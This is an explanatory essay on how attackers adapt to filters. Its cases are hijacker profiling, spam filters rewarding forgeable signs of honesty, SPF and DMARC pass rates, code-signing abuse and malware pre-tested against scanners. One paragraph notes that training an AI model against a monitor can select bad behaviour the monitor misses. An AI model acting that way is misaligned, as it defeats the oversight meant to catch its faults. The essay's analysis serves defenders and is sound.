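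Recruits who don't fit a profile may be less likely to carry out an attack successfully. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) analyses a game in which attackers choose which demographic group to recruit from, and some groups are more reliable, meaning more likely to complete an attack once past the checkpoint. In equilibrium, defenders search the more reliable groups more often, and attackers tend to send people from the less reliable ones. A profile can therefore reduce harm even if attackers learn to avoid it.

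The September 11 hijackers had taken practice flights, which led Chakrabarti and Strauss to believe that terrorists already used the method they described. But if the group had picked its members by their results on test flights, the profiling system should have identified far fewer of them than it did. According to the *Notes* of the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, the system identified ten of the 19 hijackers, though it apparently selected their leader, Mohamed Atta, at random.

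The 9/11 Commission found that the pilots and plot leaders took most of the practice flights. Atta reported that he and two others had carried box cutters on their practice flights without trouble. Learning which weapon would get through also let them choose what to send. Extra screening at the time did not look for box cutters, so it mattered little whom the system selected for it.

### Copying the signs of innocence

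Attackers can also change how they appear to the filter. In December 1999 Ahmed Ressam set out from Canada to bomb Los Angeles airport. Chakrabarti and Strauss recount that he was wanted by the French and Canadian authorities but travelled as Benni Noris, with a false passport, a driver's licence and a Costco card in that name. A background check on the name found nothing, and US customs officers let him board a ferry to Washington State. When he drove off the ferry, customs inspector Diana Dean noticed that he was nervous and decided to examine the car, where officers found the explosives.

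Copying a sign works when it is easy to acquire, hard to verify, and used by the filter. According to the 9/11 Commission, Atta asked an associate for necklaces and bracelets because he thought that clean-shaven, well-dressed hijackers would look like wealthy Saudis and attract less notice. Their appearance might have influenced a guard, but it could not have changed a score based on ticket purchases.

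An attacker who copies a sign of honesty can pass more often than the average honest person because many honest people don't have that sign. Suppose a filter passes 99% of people who show a certain document and 90% of those who don't, and half of all honest people have it. Honest people then pass 94.5% of the time. If every attacker has a perfect forgery, attackers pass 99% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 99/94.5, or about 1.05. As with website seals, the advantage shrinks as more honest people have the document. Spammers have also copied marks of honesty in email.

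### When naive attackers give up

A filter can also change which attackers remain. In the earlier example, 900 naive attackers pass 1% of the time and 100 adaptive ones pass 99% of the time. If 800 of the naive attackers give up, the miss rate rises from 10.8% to 50%, even though the filter and the remaining attackers haven't changed. The likelihood ratio of a pass rises from about one ninth to about one half.

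Yet the number of attacks that get through falls from 108 to 100. The base rate of attacks is about a fifth of what it was, so the chance that a passed item is an attack falls slightly, from 1 in 9,160 to about 1 in 9,890. A defender who watched only the miss rate would think the filter had become much worse.

Drop-out alone can't raise the attackers' pass rate above that of the attackers who stay, so it leads to a reversal only if those who stay already pass more often than honest users for some other reason.

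The history of hijacking offers weak evidence of drop-out. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) analysed more than 800 hijacking attempts from before 1986. In early 1973, American airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints. Using a statistical model, they estimate that the rate of hijackings without a terrorist motive then fell by about 63% and the rate of terrorist hijackings by about 47%, though only the first fall was statistically significant. If terrorists prepare more carefully than other hijackers, drop-out would produce this pattern.

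However, the model included only 123 terrorist hijackings, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance. The data also left out anyone security staff stopped before the gate, so the study can't separate people who gave up from people who tried and failed. The remaining hijackers didn't become more successful overall, either. Dugan and colleagues estimated that the chance of success for a hijacking from a US airport fell from 30% to 5% after the new measures. They counted a hijacking as successful if the hijacker reached their destination without immediate arrest or death.

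### Selection without a plan

Attacks can become well fitted to a filter even if no attacker understands it. Chakrabarti and Strauss compared their terrorist group to the peppered moth. In industrial areas blackened by soot, predators acted as a filter by eating pale moths and overlooking dark ones. The dark moths survived to breed, so the dark form spread without any moth knowing what predators look for.

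The same thing happens, sometimes quickly, wherever a process keeps what passes and discards what fails. Suppose one in 100 variants of an attack passes 99% of the time, while the others pass 1% of the time. If people copy only the variants that pass, the evasive kind makes up half of the population after one round, 99% after two and 99.99% after three. This can happen even if the people copying them know only that some versions worked.

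Training an AI model makes behavior that scores well more likely. If part of the score comes from a monitor, a filter that checks what the model writes, computes or does, training can favor bad behavior that the monitor misses. This can happen even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone.

*Attacks can therefore come to pass a filter through selection or by intent.* A high pass rate can show that attacks fit the filter, but not that anyone designed them to fit it. To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence of how the attack came about, such as Atta's account of carrying box cutters on practice flights. An attack that passes does the same damage either way, but the difference matters when the defender changes the filter. Selection can favor only variants that have already been tried against the new version, while an attacker with a plan can prepare for it before trying anything.

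## What happened when spam filters rewarded signs of honesty?

In the early 2000s, some spam filters gave messages credit for looking like honest mail, and spammers copied the features that earned it. The best-documented case is SpamAssassin, a free filter whose developers discussed their changes on public mailing lists.

SpamAssassin runs hundreds of small tests on each message and adds up the scores of the tests it triggers. With the usual threshold, a total of 5 or more marks the message as spam. In the 2.6 versions, mentioning Viagra in the subject line adds as much as 4.1 points, while writing the message entirely in web-page code adds less than one. The developers set many of the scores with a genetic algorithm, a program that tries many sets of scores on mail already sorted into spam and legitimate mail and keeps the sets that work best.

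A test should have a negative score if honest messages trigger it more often than spam does. Adding scores is roughly like multiplying the odds of spam by a series of likelihood ratios, and a negative score corresponds to a ratio below 1. The developers called tests with negative scores "nice" rules. These rules make a filter more accurate as long as spammers ignore them. But points are interchangeable, so a spammer who can fake one sign of honesty can use it to cancel evidence from the rest of the message.

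### Replies to messages that never existed

By May 2003 spammers were doing this routinely. Skoll (2003), whose company sold a mail filter, told other administrators in *Negative scores* that widely known negative rules invited spammers to get around the filter. He posted a list of 57 rules that he had set to zero. Some gave credit for quoting an earlier message, as a reply does. Others gave credit for a Hotmail footer, the text block of a digital signature, or a header naming a mail program such as Mutt or Pine. A spammer could type any of these into a message.

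The developers reacted in the same week. SpamAssassin's change log for May 2003 records that they recalculated the scores to weaken the nice rules and added a rule to detect messages claiming to come from several mail programs at once. Spammers had evidently been combining signs of honesty that no honest message would have together. Version 2.54 came out on 12 May with both changes, according to the release notes by Van Dinter and Mason (2004).

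Weaker credit was still credit, and the next major version went further. In June Findlay (2003), a SpamAssassin developer, wrote that version 2.60 would have no negative rules that a spammer could forge. Only three kinds would remain:

- a Bayesian test, which learns from sorted mail which words are typical of spam and of honest messages
- Bonded Sender, a list of approved mail servers, which the filter consults when a message arrives
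- the Habeas mark, a copyrighted text in the message's headers

Dropping the other rules also took credit away from honest messages. According to the notes for a test version in SpamAssassin's Debian package (2003), users would probably want a higher threshold now that the negative tests were gone. A higher threshold also lets more spam through. Findlay mentioned that the developers had not yet worked out how the filter, which trained its Bayesian test automatically, would recognise honest mail to learn from without the negative tests.

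### A poem worth eight points

Habeas was a company that let approved senders put a three-line haiku and a trademark notice in their email headers. Anyone could copy this mark, but doing so without permission was illegal, and according to eWeek, Habeas planned to sue spammers who did so for copyright and trademark infringement. SpamAssassin subtracted 8 points for the mark, so a message with almost 13 points of evidence against it could still pass. If Habeas had put the sender on its list of infringers, a second rule added 16 points.

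Version 2.60 appeared in September 2003 with the mark's credit intact. Around 11 January 2004, spammers began copying the mark on a large scale. An administrator who received at least 20 such advertisements for Viagra published the result for one of them in an undated blog post, *Spamassassin*. The tests it triggered add up as follows:

| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Bayesian test (99% or more likely to be spam) | 5.4 |
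| Seven other signs of spam | 3.5 |
| Habeas mark | −8.0 |
| Total | 0.9 |

The administrator had raised the score of the Bayesian test so that it could block a message by itself. Without the mark, this message would have scored 8.9, above the threshold of 5. To fix this, he set the mark's score to zero.

Others proposed the same change for everyone. On 25 January, guenther (2004) suggested it in *SA rules adjustment* to the developers of Evolution, a mail program that could use SpamAssassin. He also wanted the Bayesian test to ignore the Habeas headers. Users were reporting that SpamAssassin had automatically learned the marked spam as examples of honest mail, so the forged mark could also make later spam look more honest. If users corrected this by hand, the test would learn to treat the haiku as a sign of spam, which would penalise senders entitled to use it. SpamAssassin 2.62, released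 a week earlier, had changed the filter to recognise the mark even when its lines were out of order, and as far as guenther knew the score was still −8.

That score came from tests on mail sent before the forgeries, when the mark was still a sign of honesty. Guenther suspected that most users were now receiving more marked spam than marked honest mail. This would make the 8-point credit indefensible, but it would not by itself make the mark evidence of spam, because most email was spam anyway. None of these accounts gives the share of spam or the share of honest mail that carried the mark, so the likelihood ratio is unknown.

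Habeas did sue, and in April 2004 a federal court in California ordered William Carson to pay the company $104,103, according to ClickZ's *Spam Fighter Habeas Wins One*. The judge found that his copying was "specifically designed to circumvent the spam filters". This is unusually direct evidence of intent, but nothing in the case links Carson to the January wave. InternetNews' *Habeas Settles Another Affiliate Spam Suit* reported the claim against him in 2003. A message got the credit as soon as it arrived, but the legal penalty came months later and only if Habeas could identify the spammer.

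By version 3.0, SpamAssassin was giving about 2 to 3 points of credit to messages that had not passed through any untrusted mail server. A spammer can't get this credit just by adding text to a message, though it depends on the filter correctly identifying which servers to trust.

### Adding innocent words

The Bayesian test had survived the purge of 2003 because it had no fixed list of signs to copy, but it also rewarded messages for looking honest, one word at a time. If a word appears in 10% of honest messages and 1% of spam, a simple Bayesian filter divides the odds of spam by ten when a message contains it. Three such words divide the odds by 1,000, and a spammer can paste them in below the advertisement.

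In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words typical of honest mail a spammer had to add to get spam past a filter. They attacked two kinds of filter, naive Bayes, which treats words as independent, and maximum entropy, which fits the weights of all the words together. A spammer who had no access to the filter and had to guess which words to add could get half of the blocked spam through with 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked could do the same with 30.

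The obvious defence is to retrain the filter on the altered spam. In the example, once 10% of spam contains the word, it is as common in spam as in honest mail and no longer affects the odds. If spammers keep copying it until half of all spam contains it, the retrained filter multiplies the odds of spam by five for any message with the word. The word that once indicated honesty now counts against honest people who use it. Spammers can then move on to other words, so the defender has to keep retraining.

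A year earlier, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had tried to build the spammer's response into the filter. *Adversarial Classification* treats filtering as a game in which changing a message involves some loss for the spammer, for instance because added words make the advertisement less effective. The spammer makes the change with the smallest loss that gets the message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, unless that loss is greater than the value of a delivered message. The improved filter calculates this response in advance. When it receives an apparently honest message, it also identifies spam messages that a spammer could have turned into it with little loss, and counts their probability towards spam.

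In experiments on email, this filter did much better against altered spam than one trained in the usual way. However, the filter had information about what the spammer gave up by making each change, and the spammer adapted only to the ordinary filter. Real spammers could adapt to the new filter too, and computing where that contest would settle was much harder than computing one round of it.

### Proof of address

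Sender authentication gave filters a sign of honesty that outsiders could not simply type into a message. Email lets anyone put any address in the sender field. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) addresses this by letting the owner of an internet domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send mail for it. When a message arrives, the receiving server checks whether it came from a server on the list. The message passes if it did and fails if the owner has ruled out the server it came from. The result can also be inconclusive, and a domain without a list gives no result.

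Two later standards built on this. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can verify. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) requires the domain confirmed by SPF or DKIM to match the one in the sender address the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner say how they want receivers to handle messages that fail.

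All three stop strangers from using somebody else's domain, but a spammer can still pass with a domain of his own. Scott Chasin of the email-security company MX Logic pointed out in TechNewsWorld's *Survey Finds Spammers Embracing Sender Authentication* that anyone could buy a domain for $5, publish an SPF record for it and then throw the domain away. Steve Linford, founder of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, added that the record could approve every address on the internet.

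### Thirty-four per cent more spam

At the end of August 2004, another security company, CipherTrust, reported that "34 percent more spam is passing SPF checks than legitimate e-mail" (*Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard*, 2004). It had analysed about two million messages that its customers received between May and August. People have taken this figure to mean that an SPF pass was a sign of spam.

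The 34% is usually read as a comparison of message counts, with 134 spam messages passing for every 100 honest ones. On that reading, spam made up about 57% of the mail that passed, so an SPF pass raised the odds of spam only if less than 57% of all mail was spam. Spam's measured share that summer was well above this. ClickZ's monthly column *The Deadly Duo* (2004) reported figures from the filtering company Brightmail of 64% in May and 65% in June, and ClickZ gave 65% again for July. ClickZ also reported that another filtering company, Postini, measured between 75% and 78% in each month from May to August.

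| Spam as a share of all mail | Likelihood ratio of an SPF pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 |
| 57.3% | 1.00 |
| 65% (Brightmail, June and July) | 0.72 |
| 76% (Postini, June and August) | 0.42 |

On this reading, there was no reversal. If CipherTrust's customers received a typical amount of spam, a pass made a message slightly less likely to be spam, even though most of the mail that passed was spam.

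But the 34% may instead compare rates. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.34, and a pass would have made spam more likely. A reader's comment at The Internet Patrol gives the pass rates as 3.8% for spam and 2.8% for legitimate mail, a ratio of 1.36. An anonymous comment is a weak source, but other reports lend it some support. Route Fifty's *E-mail sender authentication* (2004) gives a similar figure for spam, 3.6%, and concludes that spammers were publishing SPF records at a higher rate than other senders. A CipherTrust engineer told TechNewsWorld the same thing.

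Roberts (2004), reporting for the IDG News Service, supports the first reading. CipherTrust's technology chief, Paul Judge, told him that about 5% of incoming mail came from domains with valid records and that slightly more of this mail was spam than legitimate. If 3.8% of spam and 2.8% of honest mail had passed while 65% of all mail was spam, spam would have made up about 72% of the mail that passed, which is more than the slight majority Judge described. Both accounts could be true if about half of CipherTrust's sample was spam, but the press release did not give the proportion. The 34% figure is therefore compatible with a reversal in that sample but is not good evidence of one.

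In the same release, CipherTrust reported that a spam message was three times as likely to pass SPF as to fail it. That figure covers only spam, but TechNewsWorld misreported it as a comparison with legitimate mail, saying that spam was three times as likely to pass. That would have been a likelihood ratio of 3.

Supporters of SPF attacked the study. A mailing-list post by Richard (2004) relays the complaint that CipherTrust sold a competing system and that nobody else had found the same figures. CipherTrust had an interest in showing that SPF was not enough, but its product also used SPF, as one of more than a thousand features. Richard's experience was very different from the study's findings. He had been letting all mail that passed SPF skip his spam filter, and only one piece of junk had reached him, from a company whose product he had registered. Rejecting mail that failed SPF had cut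 his spam by 50% to 80%, although only 1.3% of the spam in CipherTrust's study had failed. One person's server is weak evidence, but the gap shows how much the result depended on who was receiving the mail.

Bortzmeyer (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, also found few SPF records in his own spam, and reasoned that spammers had no reason to hurry to adopt SPF while few sites checked it. He and Bissex (2004) both objected that SPF was meant to confirm the domain, not to identify honest mail. A separate reputation system could then judge whether the domain deserved trust. This defence of SPF is sound, and it implies that a filter should give little credit for a pass alone.

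Skoll (2004), in *OT but interesting hopefully*, joked that the simple solution was to penalise mail that passed. He added that if CipherTrust was right, SpamAssassin's genetic algorithm would add that penalty by itself. It would, but spammers could then stop publishing records while honest senders were still penalised. Whoever sets the weight of a fakeable sign therefore needs to consider how spammers will respond.

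### From early adopters to everyone

MX Logic's figures come closer to showing a reversal, though they count published SPF records instead of passes. *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts* (Callaghan, 2004) reports that the company found SPF records for 10% of spam, while iTnews' *Spammers using new email authentication protocol* reports that it found them for 16% of a sample of 400,000 spam messages. CipherTrust had found them for just under 5%. In June 2005, MX Logic (2005) examined 17.7 million messages of all kinds and found that 9% came from domains with an SPF record, and that 84% of those were "spam sending domains".

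If the 84% refers to messages (the wording is unclear), having a record was evidence of spam as long as spam made up less than 84% of all mail, a share MX Logic did not state. Some of this spam must have failed the check because it used another sender's domain. In CipherTrust's sample, about a quarter of the spam from domains with records failed. If the same was true here and all the honest mail passed, spam made up about 79% of the passes. Postini's monthly figures for spam's share of all mail ranged from 75% to 79% in 2004. If the share was still in that range in June 2005, the likelihood ratio of a pass was between about 1.0 and 1.3, so a pass was either uninformative or weak evidence of spam.

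In later measurements, by contrast, messages that passed SPF were less likely to be spam. Mori, Takahashi and colleagues (2011), in *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?*, analysed nearly four million messages that one company network received in a month. Of the messages that a commercial filter classed as spam, 11.1% passed SPF, compared with 45.8% of the legitimate ones. A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.24 and lowered the chance that a message was spam from 40% to 14%. The network's defences had already turned away many automated senders before this filtering, so the ratio for all the mail sent to it may have been different.

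Microsoft's *Think SPF is widely deployed?*, an undated post from DMARC's early days, reports on billions of messages left after Microsoft blocked known bad senders. Of all these messages, 90% were honest, compared with 94% of those that passed SPF, so passing multiplied the odds that a message was dishonest by about 0.57.

Even where a pass was reassuring, spam that passed SPF was harder to catch by other means. *Some statistics on SPF and spam* (darxus, 2013) gives the results of a test over the Christmas holidays of 2012, in which Martijn Grooten of Virus Bulletin sent about 60,000 spam messages through 21 filters. On average, 0.93 of the 21 filters missed a message that passed SPF, and 0.24 missed one that failed. Messages that passed were enriched among the misses, making up 27% of them but only 13% of the spam. SPF need not have caused this. Grooten warned against assuming that it did,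 and spammers who take the trouble to publish a record may also be better at evading filters in other ways.

According to darxus's reply, 0.96% of honest messages in SpamAssassin's test mail failed SPF outright, compared with only 0.02% of spam. Bissex had called failure an excellent sign of forgery, but in this mail it suggested that a message was honest. Honest mail often fails by accident, for example when someone forwards it through another server, while spammers can avoid failing by using a domain of their own or one without an SPF record. On Mori's network, however, spam failed more often (5.4%) than legitimate mail (1.0%).

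How a spammer writes the record can reveal more than the result of the check. Mori and colleagues found hundreds of spam domains whose records approved every address on the internet, so hijacked computers anywhere could send mail that passed. They found no legitimate domain with such a record. Other spam domains approved the servers of well-known email providers, apparently to look respectable.

Fernandez, Korczyński and Duda (2022) used such differences to detect spam domains in *Early Detection of Spam Domains with Passive DNS and SPF*. They monitored newly registered domains and trained a classifier on the rules in their SPF records and on how often mail servers looked those records up. It caught a significant share of spam domains with few false alarms. It could flag a domain after a single lookup of its record, before the domain had sent any spam. A spammer can copy the kind of record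 an honest domain uses, but a record that approves only a few servers is of little use for sending mail from thousands of hijacked computers.

Honest mail now normally passes authentication, and so does much phishing. The security company Darktrace found that 62% of 17.8 million phishing emails passed DMARC, an authentication check, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 86.4% of all mail passed in early 2025 and 89.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Its figures come from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic. Dividing 62% by either overall pass rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, so a pass would lower a 1 in 1,000 chance of phishing to about 1 in 1,400.

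The two percentages come from different companies and different mail, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Darktrace could count only the phishing it recognised. A DMARCPulse blog post also cites a Cloudflare figure that nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed DMARC. With a pass rate of 54%, the ratio would be 1.15, and a pass would be slight evidence of phishing. The higher pass rates are more plausible for ordinary mail because they varied little over a year and a half, but only a count of phishing and honest mail from the same inboxes could show what the ratio really is.

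A pass can no longer be as strong a sign of an attack, because more honest mail now passes. When about 3% of honest mail passed SPF, as the comment on CipherTrust's study suggests, a pass could in principle have multiplied the odds of spam by more than 30. With 89% of honest mail passing DMARC, a pass can raise the odds of phishing by at most 12%. SpamAssassin gives a message that passes DMARC a credit of 0.001 points, according to its current documentation.

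## Is software that is signed, or that no scanner flags, safer?

Code signing does for programs roughly what DKIM does for email. A software publisher buys a certificate from a certification authority, such as DigiCert or Sectigo, which is supposed to check the publisher's identity first. The publisher then uses a secret key to sign a digital fingerprint of the program, and attaches the signature and certificate to the file. Windows checks both when somebody opens a downloaded program, and shows a milder warning if they are valid. A one-year certificate cost between $60 and $500 in 2015, according to *Certified PUP* by Kotzias, Matic and colleagues.

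A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, and that the signer held a key an authority had linked to a named publisher. It doesn't prove that the program is harmless, because the authority checks the publisher and never sees the program. The signer may also not be the named publisher, if somebody stole the key or used another company's identity to get the certificate.

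### Two thirds of malicious downloads

In a study of about 3 million downloads, malicious programs were about twice as likely as benign ones to carry a valid signature. Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci reported this in *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, using downloads that the security company Trend Micro had recorded on 1.1 million machines over seven months of 2014. They classed a file as malicious if at least one of ten leading antivirus products detected it, and as benign if it was on a list of known good software or no product flagged it even after almost two years.

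Trend Micro's *Understanding Code Signing Abuse in Malware Campaigns* reports that 66% of the malicious files were signed, compared with 30.7% of the benign ones. If a signature counts as passing the filter, the likelihood ratio is about 2.2. Among files downloaded with a web browser, the figures were 81% and 32.1%, a ratio of about 2.5. If one in ten of these browser downloads were malicious, a valid signature would raise the probability that a file is malicious from 10% to about 22%.

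The sample contained a larger share of rare programs than people's computers typically do. Trend Micro recorded a download only if the user ran the program, fewer than 20 of the monitored machines had already downloaded it, and it came from an address that was not on a list of trusted sources. This left out Microsoft's updates and most popular programs, so the 30.7% is the share of rare benign programs that were signed. The result depends heavily on that figure. If 90% of benign programs had been signed, the same 66% for malicious programs would have given a ratio of 0.73, and a signature would have been weak evidence that a program was safe.

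Rahbarinia and colleagues also couldn't label 83% of the files, even after two years. Of these unknown files, 38.4% were signed. The ratio would be about 1.7 if all the unknown files were benign and about 1.3 if all were malicious. But it could fall below 1 if the signed ones were mostly benign and the unsigned ones mostly malicious.

### Which malicious files carry signatures

Kotzias and colleagues seem to contradict this result, concluding that malware is rarely signed. They examined about 342,000 malicious or unwanted files collected up to February 2015 and separated malware, such as programs that steal passwords, from potentially unwanted programs (PUPs). A PUP is typically a toolbar, a program that inserts advertisements, or an installer that bundles several other programs with the one the user wanted. Their counts imply that about 85% of the PUPs were signed, but only about 9% of the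 malware was.

Only 37% of the signed malware had ever had a valid signature, compared with 99.8% of the signed PUPs. So perhaps 3% of all the malware had ever carried a signature that Windows would accept. The most common defect was a signature that didn't match the file, often because the malware's author had copied it from a legitimate program.

Trend Micro's figures show the same split when broken down by type. The last column divides each type's signing rate across all downloads by 30.7%, the signing rate for benign files.

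| Type of file | Files | Signed, all downloads | Signed, browser downloads | Likelihood ratio of a signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droppers (install other programs) | 43,423 | 85.6% | 95.4% | 2.8 |
| PUPs | 31,018 | 76.0% | 79.6% | 2.5 |
| Malicious, type unknown | 60,609 | 65.1% | 71.3% | 2.1 |
| Trojans (pose as something useful) | 22,413 | 59.9% | 81.3% | 2.0 |
| Ransomware | 563 | 44.4% | 68.7% | 1.4 |
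| Adware | 29,345 | 43.1% | 91.8% | 1.4 |
| Bots | 1,092 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.05 |
| Banking malware | 1,719 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| Honest files | 43,601 | 30.7% | 32.1% | |

A signature raised the odds that a file was a dropper rather than a benign program by a factor of about 2.8, but cut the odds that it was banking malware by a factor of about 25. Worms, spyware and fake antivirus programs, which are not in the table, were also signed less often than benign files.

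The reversal remains when files labelled as adware or PUPs are removed, since 69% of the remaining malicious files were signed. But those labels miss some unwanted software. Somoto, the top signer of trojans, was also among the top signers of droppers and PUPs. Firseria and InstallCore, two of the largest families in the Trend Micro data, are among the ten largest operations that Kotzias and colleagues classed as PUPs. Much of the software counted as malicious in one study was classed as merely unwanted in the other. Whether a signature was a bad sign in 2014 therefore depends largely on whether the filter is supposed to stop adware and bundled installers.

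The makers of such programs had good reason to buy certificates, because they needed people to download and open a file, which is when Windows shows its warning. Banking malware often arrives later, on a machine that a dropper has already infected, so nobody has to be persuaded to open it. Trend Micro adds that certificates are expensive, so criminals spend the money on the files that run first. The gap between 43.1% and 91.8% for adware fits this explanation. The low figure for banking malware is less reassuring than it looks, because a signed dropper can install an unsigned banking program.

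Identity checks did little to stop these companies, many of which could register under real names. As with TRUSTe's privacy seal, who applied mattered more than how carefully applicants were checked. OutBrowse, a distributor of bundled software, obtained 97 certificates from five authorities through 40 companies in six countries, at an estimated cost of $27,300. It used them to sign thousands of files, at a cost of a few dollars per file at most. An honest developer who gives away a small program might never recover the price of one certificate.

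Another data set from the same period gives a weaker result. Dumitraș (2015) used the security company Symantec's records of download activity on 5 million Windows machines. Of the malicious programs that downloaded other programs, 55.5% were signed but only 22.4% had valid certificates. He says benign software is usually signed. If even a quarter of the benign downloaders in his data had valid certificates, a valid certificate lowered the odds that a downloader was malicious.

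### Signatures for hire

Criminals have since become better at getting valid signatures for malware proper. The largest recent study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), covers 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them signed after 2017. PUPs still made up 88% of the files signed with certificates from recognised authorities. But the number of malicious files signed with such certificates was four times as high in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years.

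Recognised authorities had issued 11,797 certificates that abusers used to sign malware in this collection. The abusers had stolen a publisher's key, used a real company's identity or invented a company. Zhao and colleagues put much of the blame on the authorities' identity checks, which rely on company databases of uneven quality and often miss a known abuser who applies under a slightly different name. In one case Sectigo revoked two certificates, then issued 16 more to the same abuser, who used false identities, and revoked only seven of those. Higher prices didn't clearly keep abusers away, though a comparison of ten authorities could easily miss a modest effect.

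Certificate authorities had revoked only 17.6% of the certificates that signed malware, and sometimes they no longer can. Windows accepts a revocation only if the authority signs it with the same intermediate certificate it used to issue the bad one. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that certificate's key, and it can then no longer revoke anything issued under it. The malware's signature can still stay valid indefinitely, because a timestamp shows that the malware was signed before the certificate expired. Zhao and colleagues call certificates that can't be revoked but whose signatures stay valid "ghost certificates", and found that 39% of the abused certificates still unrevoked met these conditions.

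These numbers show that abuse is common, but they don't give a likelihood ratio. Zhao and colleagues also gathered 15 million honest files, but only signed ones, so their data can't show what share of honest software is signed. Among certificate authorities, Sectigo had a much larger share of the abused certificates than of the honest signatures, while Microsoft had a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues thought Microsoft's result might mean that it was very good at preventing abuse.

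Their files ran only to October 2024, and by May 2025 criminals were exploiting Microsoft's signing service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that obtained more than 1,000 certificates from the service, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours. The group's customers paid $5,000 to $9,000 to have their malware signed, and one of them had a fake Microsoft Teams installer signed that enabled a ransomware attack. Microsoft revoked the certificates and, in May 2026, seized the group's website.

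Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) points out that criminals used to buy certificates one at a time, whereas Fox Tempest's customers only had to upload a file to have it signed. A ransomware group therefore no longer needs to know how to deceive a certificate authority. The prices customers paid show that a valid signature is worth a lot to an attacker.

### Testing against the scanners first

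Antivirus scanners examine the program itself, so a signature in someone else's name is less likely to get malware past them. But malware authors can run the same scanners. VirusTotal, a public website, checks an uploaded file with more than 50 antivirus engines. heise's *Operation Endgame* explains that criminals who test there expose their malware, because the site keeps every file. Counter-antivirus services sell the same kind of test in private.

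Dutch, American and Finnish authorities took AVCheck, one of the largest of these services, offline in May 2025. Its customers could check which antivirus products would detect their malware before they used it, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, announced the seizure of four domains on 27 May. Some offered "crypting", which disguises malware so that scanners have trouble recognising it. Investigators had bought the services undercover, and court documents allege links to known ransomware groups. Dutch police later arrested a man suspected of running AVCheck, SC Media reported in *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*.

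Malware authors who test this way release only versions that pass, so a clean scan on the day of release does almost nothing to rule out their malware. The official statements give no figure for how much new malware is tested this way.

### New files and old files

A clean scan means much more for an old file than for a new one, because antivirus companies have had time to study the old file and its author can't withdraw it. To see how large the difference might be, we need to know what share of new files are malicious. Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017), in *Large-scale identification of malicious singleton files*, studied billions of program files on 100 million computers. They found that 94% of the files were present on only one machine, and that benign files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1 among these. A file that exists on one machine isn't always new, but antivirus companies have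 had just as little chance to study it.

Suppose that 98% of harmless files pass every engine without a flag. If 95% of malicious files also pass on the day of release, a clean scan lowers the chance that a file is malicious only from 1 in 81 to about 1 in 84. If the engines improve over two months and then miss only 5% of the same malicious files, a clean scan lowers the chance from 1 in 81 to about 1 in 1,570. These pass rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever malware authors test their files before release and scanners improve afterwards.

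Even if a clean scan made malware more likely, the effect would be small. If each of 50 engines wrongly flagged one harmless file in 1,000, independently of the others, about 95% of harmless files would get no flags. A clean scan would then be at most about 1.05 times as likely for new malware as for a harmless file, even if every new piece of malware passed.

Zhao and colleagues found that malware was first detected on VirusTotal an average of 51 days after it was signed, or 66 days if it was signed with stolen keys. Part of this delay may be the time before anybody uploaded the file, and a few very late detections can raise an average. Kotzias and colleagues found that half of their timestamped files reached VirusTotal within 1.3 days, but 8% took more than a month. However, both studies included only files that several engines eventually flagged, so neither could count malware that every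 engine still misses.

A file's age helps show that it is safe only if somebody has scanned it again. Rahbarinia and colleagues did not consider early scans alone enough to call an unlisted file benign. If the first and last scans were less than 14 days apart, they labelled the file "likely benign" and left it out of their analysis.

Attackers can also keep making new files. SoftPulse, another large PUP operation, produced about 97 new signed files a day over seven months, according to Kotzias and colleagues. Each was new to any scanner that recognised files by their exact contents. Defenders can't block every new file, though, because nearly all the files that Li and colleagues found on only one machine were benign.

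### Test uploads that gave sellers away

Some criminals test in public, and researchers have used this to predict attacks. Sawabe, Hayashi and Koike (2024), in *P-Wave of Malicious Code Signing*, tracked malware in MSIX, a Windows installer format that requires a valid signature. Malicious and harmless installers both need one to work, so the signature by itself has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Sawabe and colleagues examined more than 300 malicious MSIX files from February 2023 to March 2024 and found that they were signed with 24 different certificates. For seven of these certificates, someone had uploaded a harmless program signed with the same certificate to an online scanning service two to 70 days before the first malicious file appeared. One uploader had submitted copies of PuTTY, a well-known free program, signed with several different certificates. The researchers concluded that the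 uploaders were certificate sellers, checking that scanners would accept the certificates before selling them.

If so, a new upload from the same source should point to a certificate that somebody will soon abuse. Three of the certificates the PuTTY uploader had tested first appeared in attacks in April 2024. Attackers used ten new certificates that month. Six had appeared in earlier test uploads, four of them from uploaders the researchers already knew. The method could have given warning of those four between 79 and 125 days before the first malicious file appeared.

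The scanners correctly passed these uploads, because the programs were harmless. The evidence was that someone had tested them, and the clean results added nothing to it. Sellers can easily hide this evidence from defenders by testing in private. The trade has continued: a seller's account name that Sawabe and colleagues mention, arbadakarba2000, appears again in Microsoft's report on Fox Tempest.

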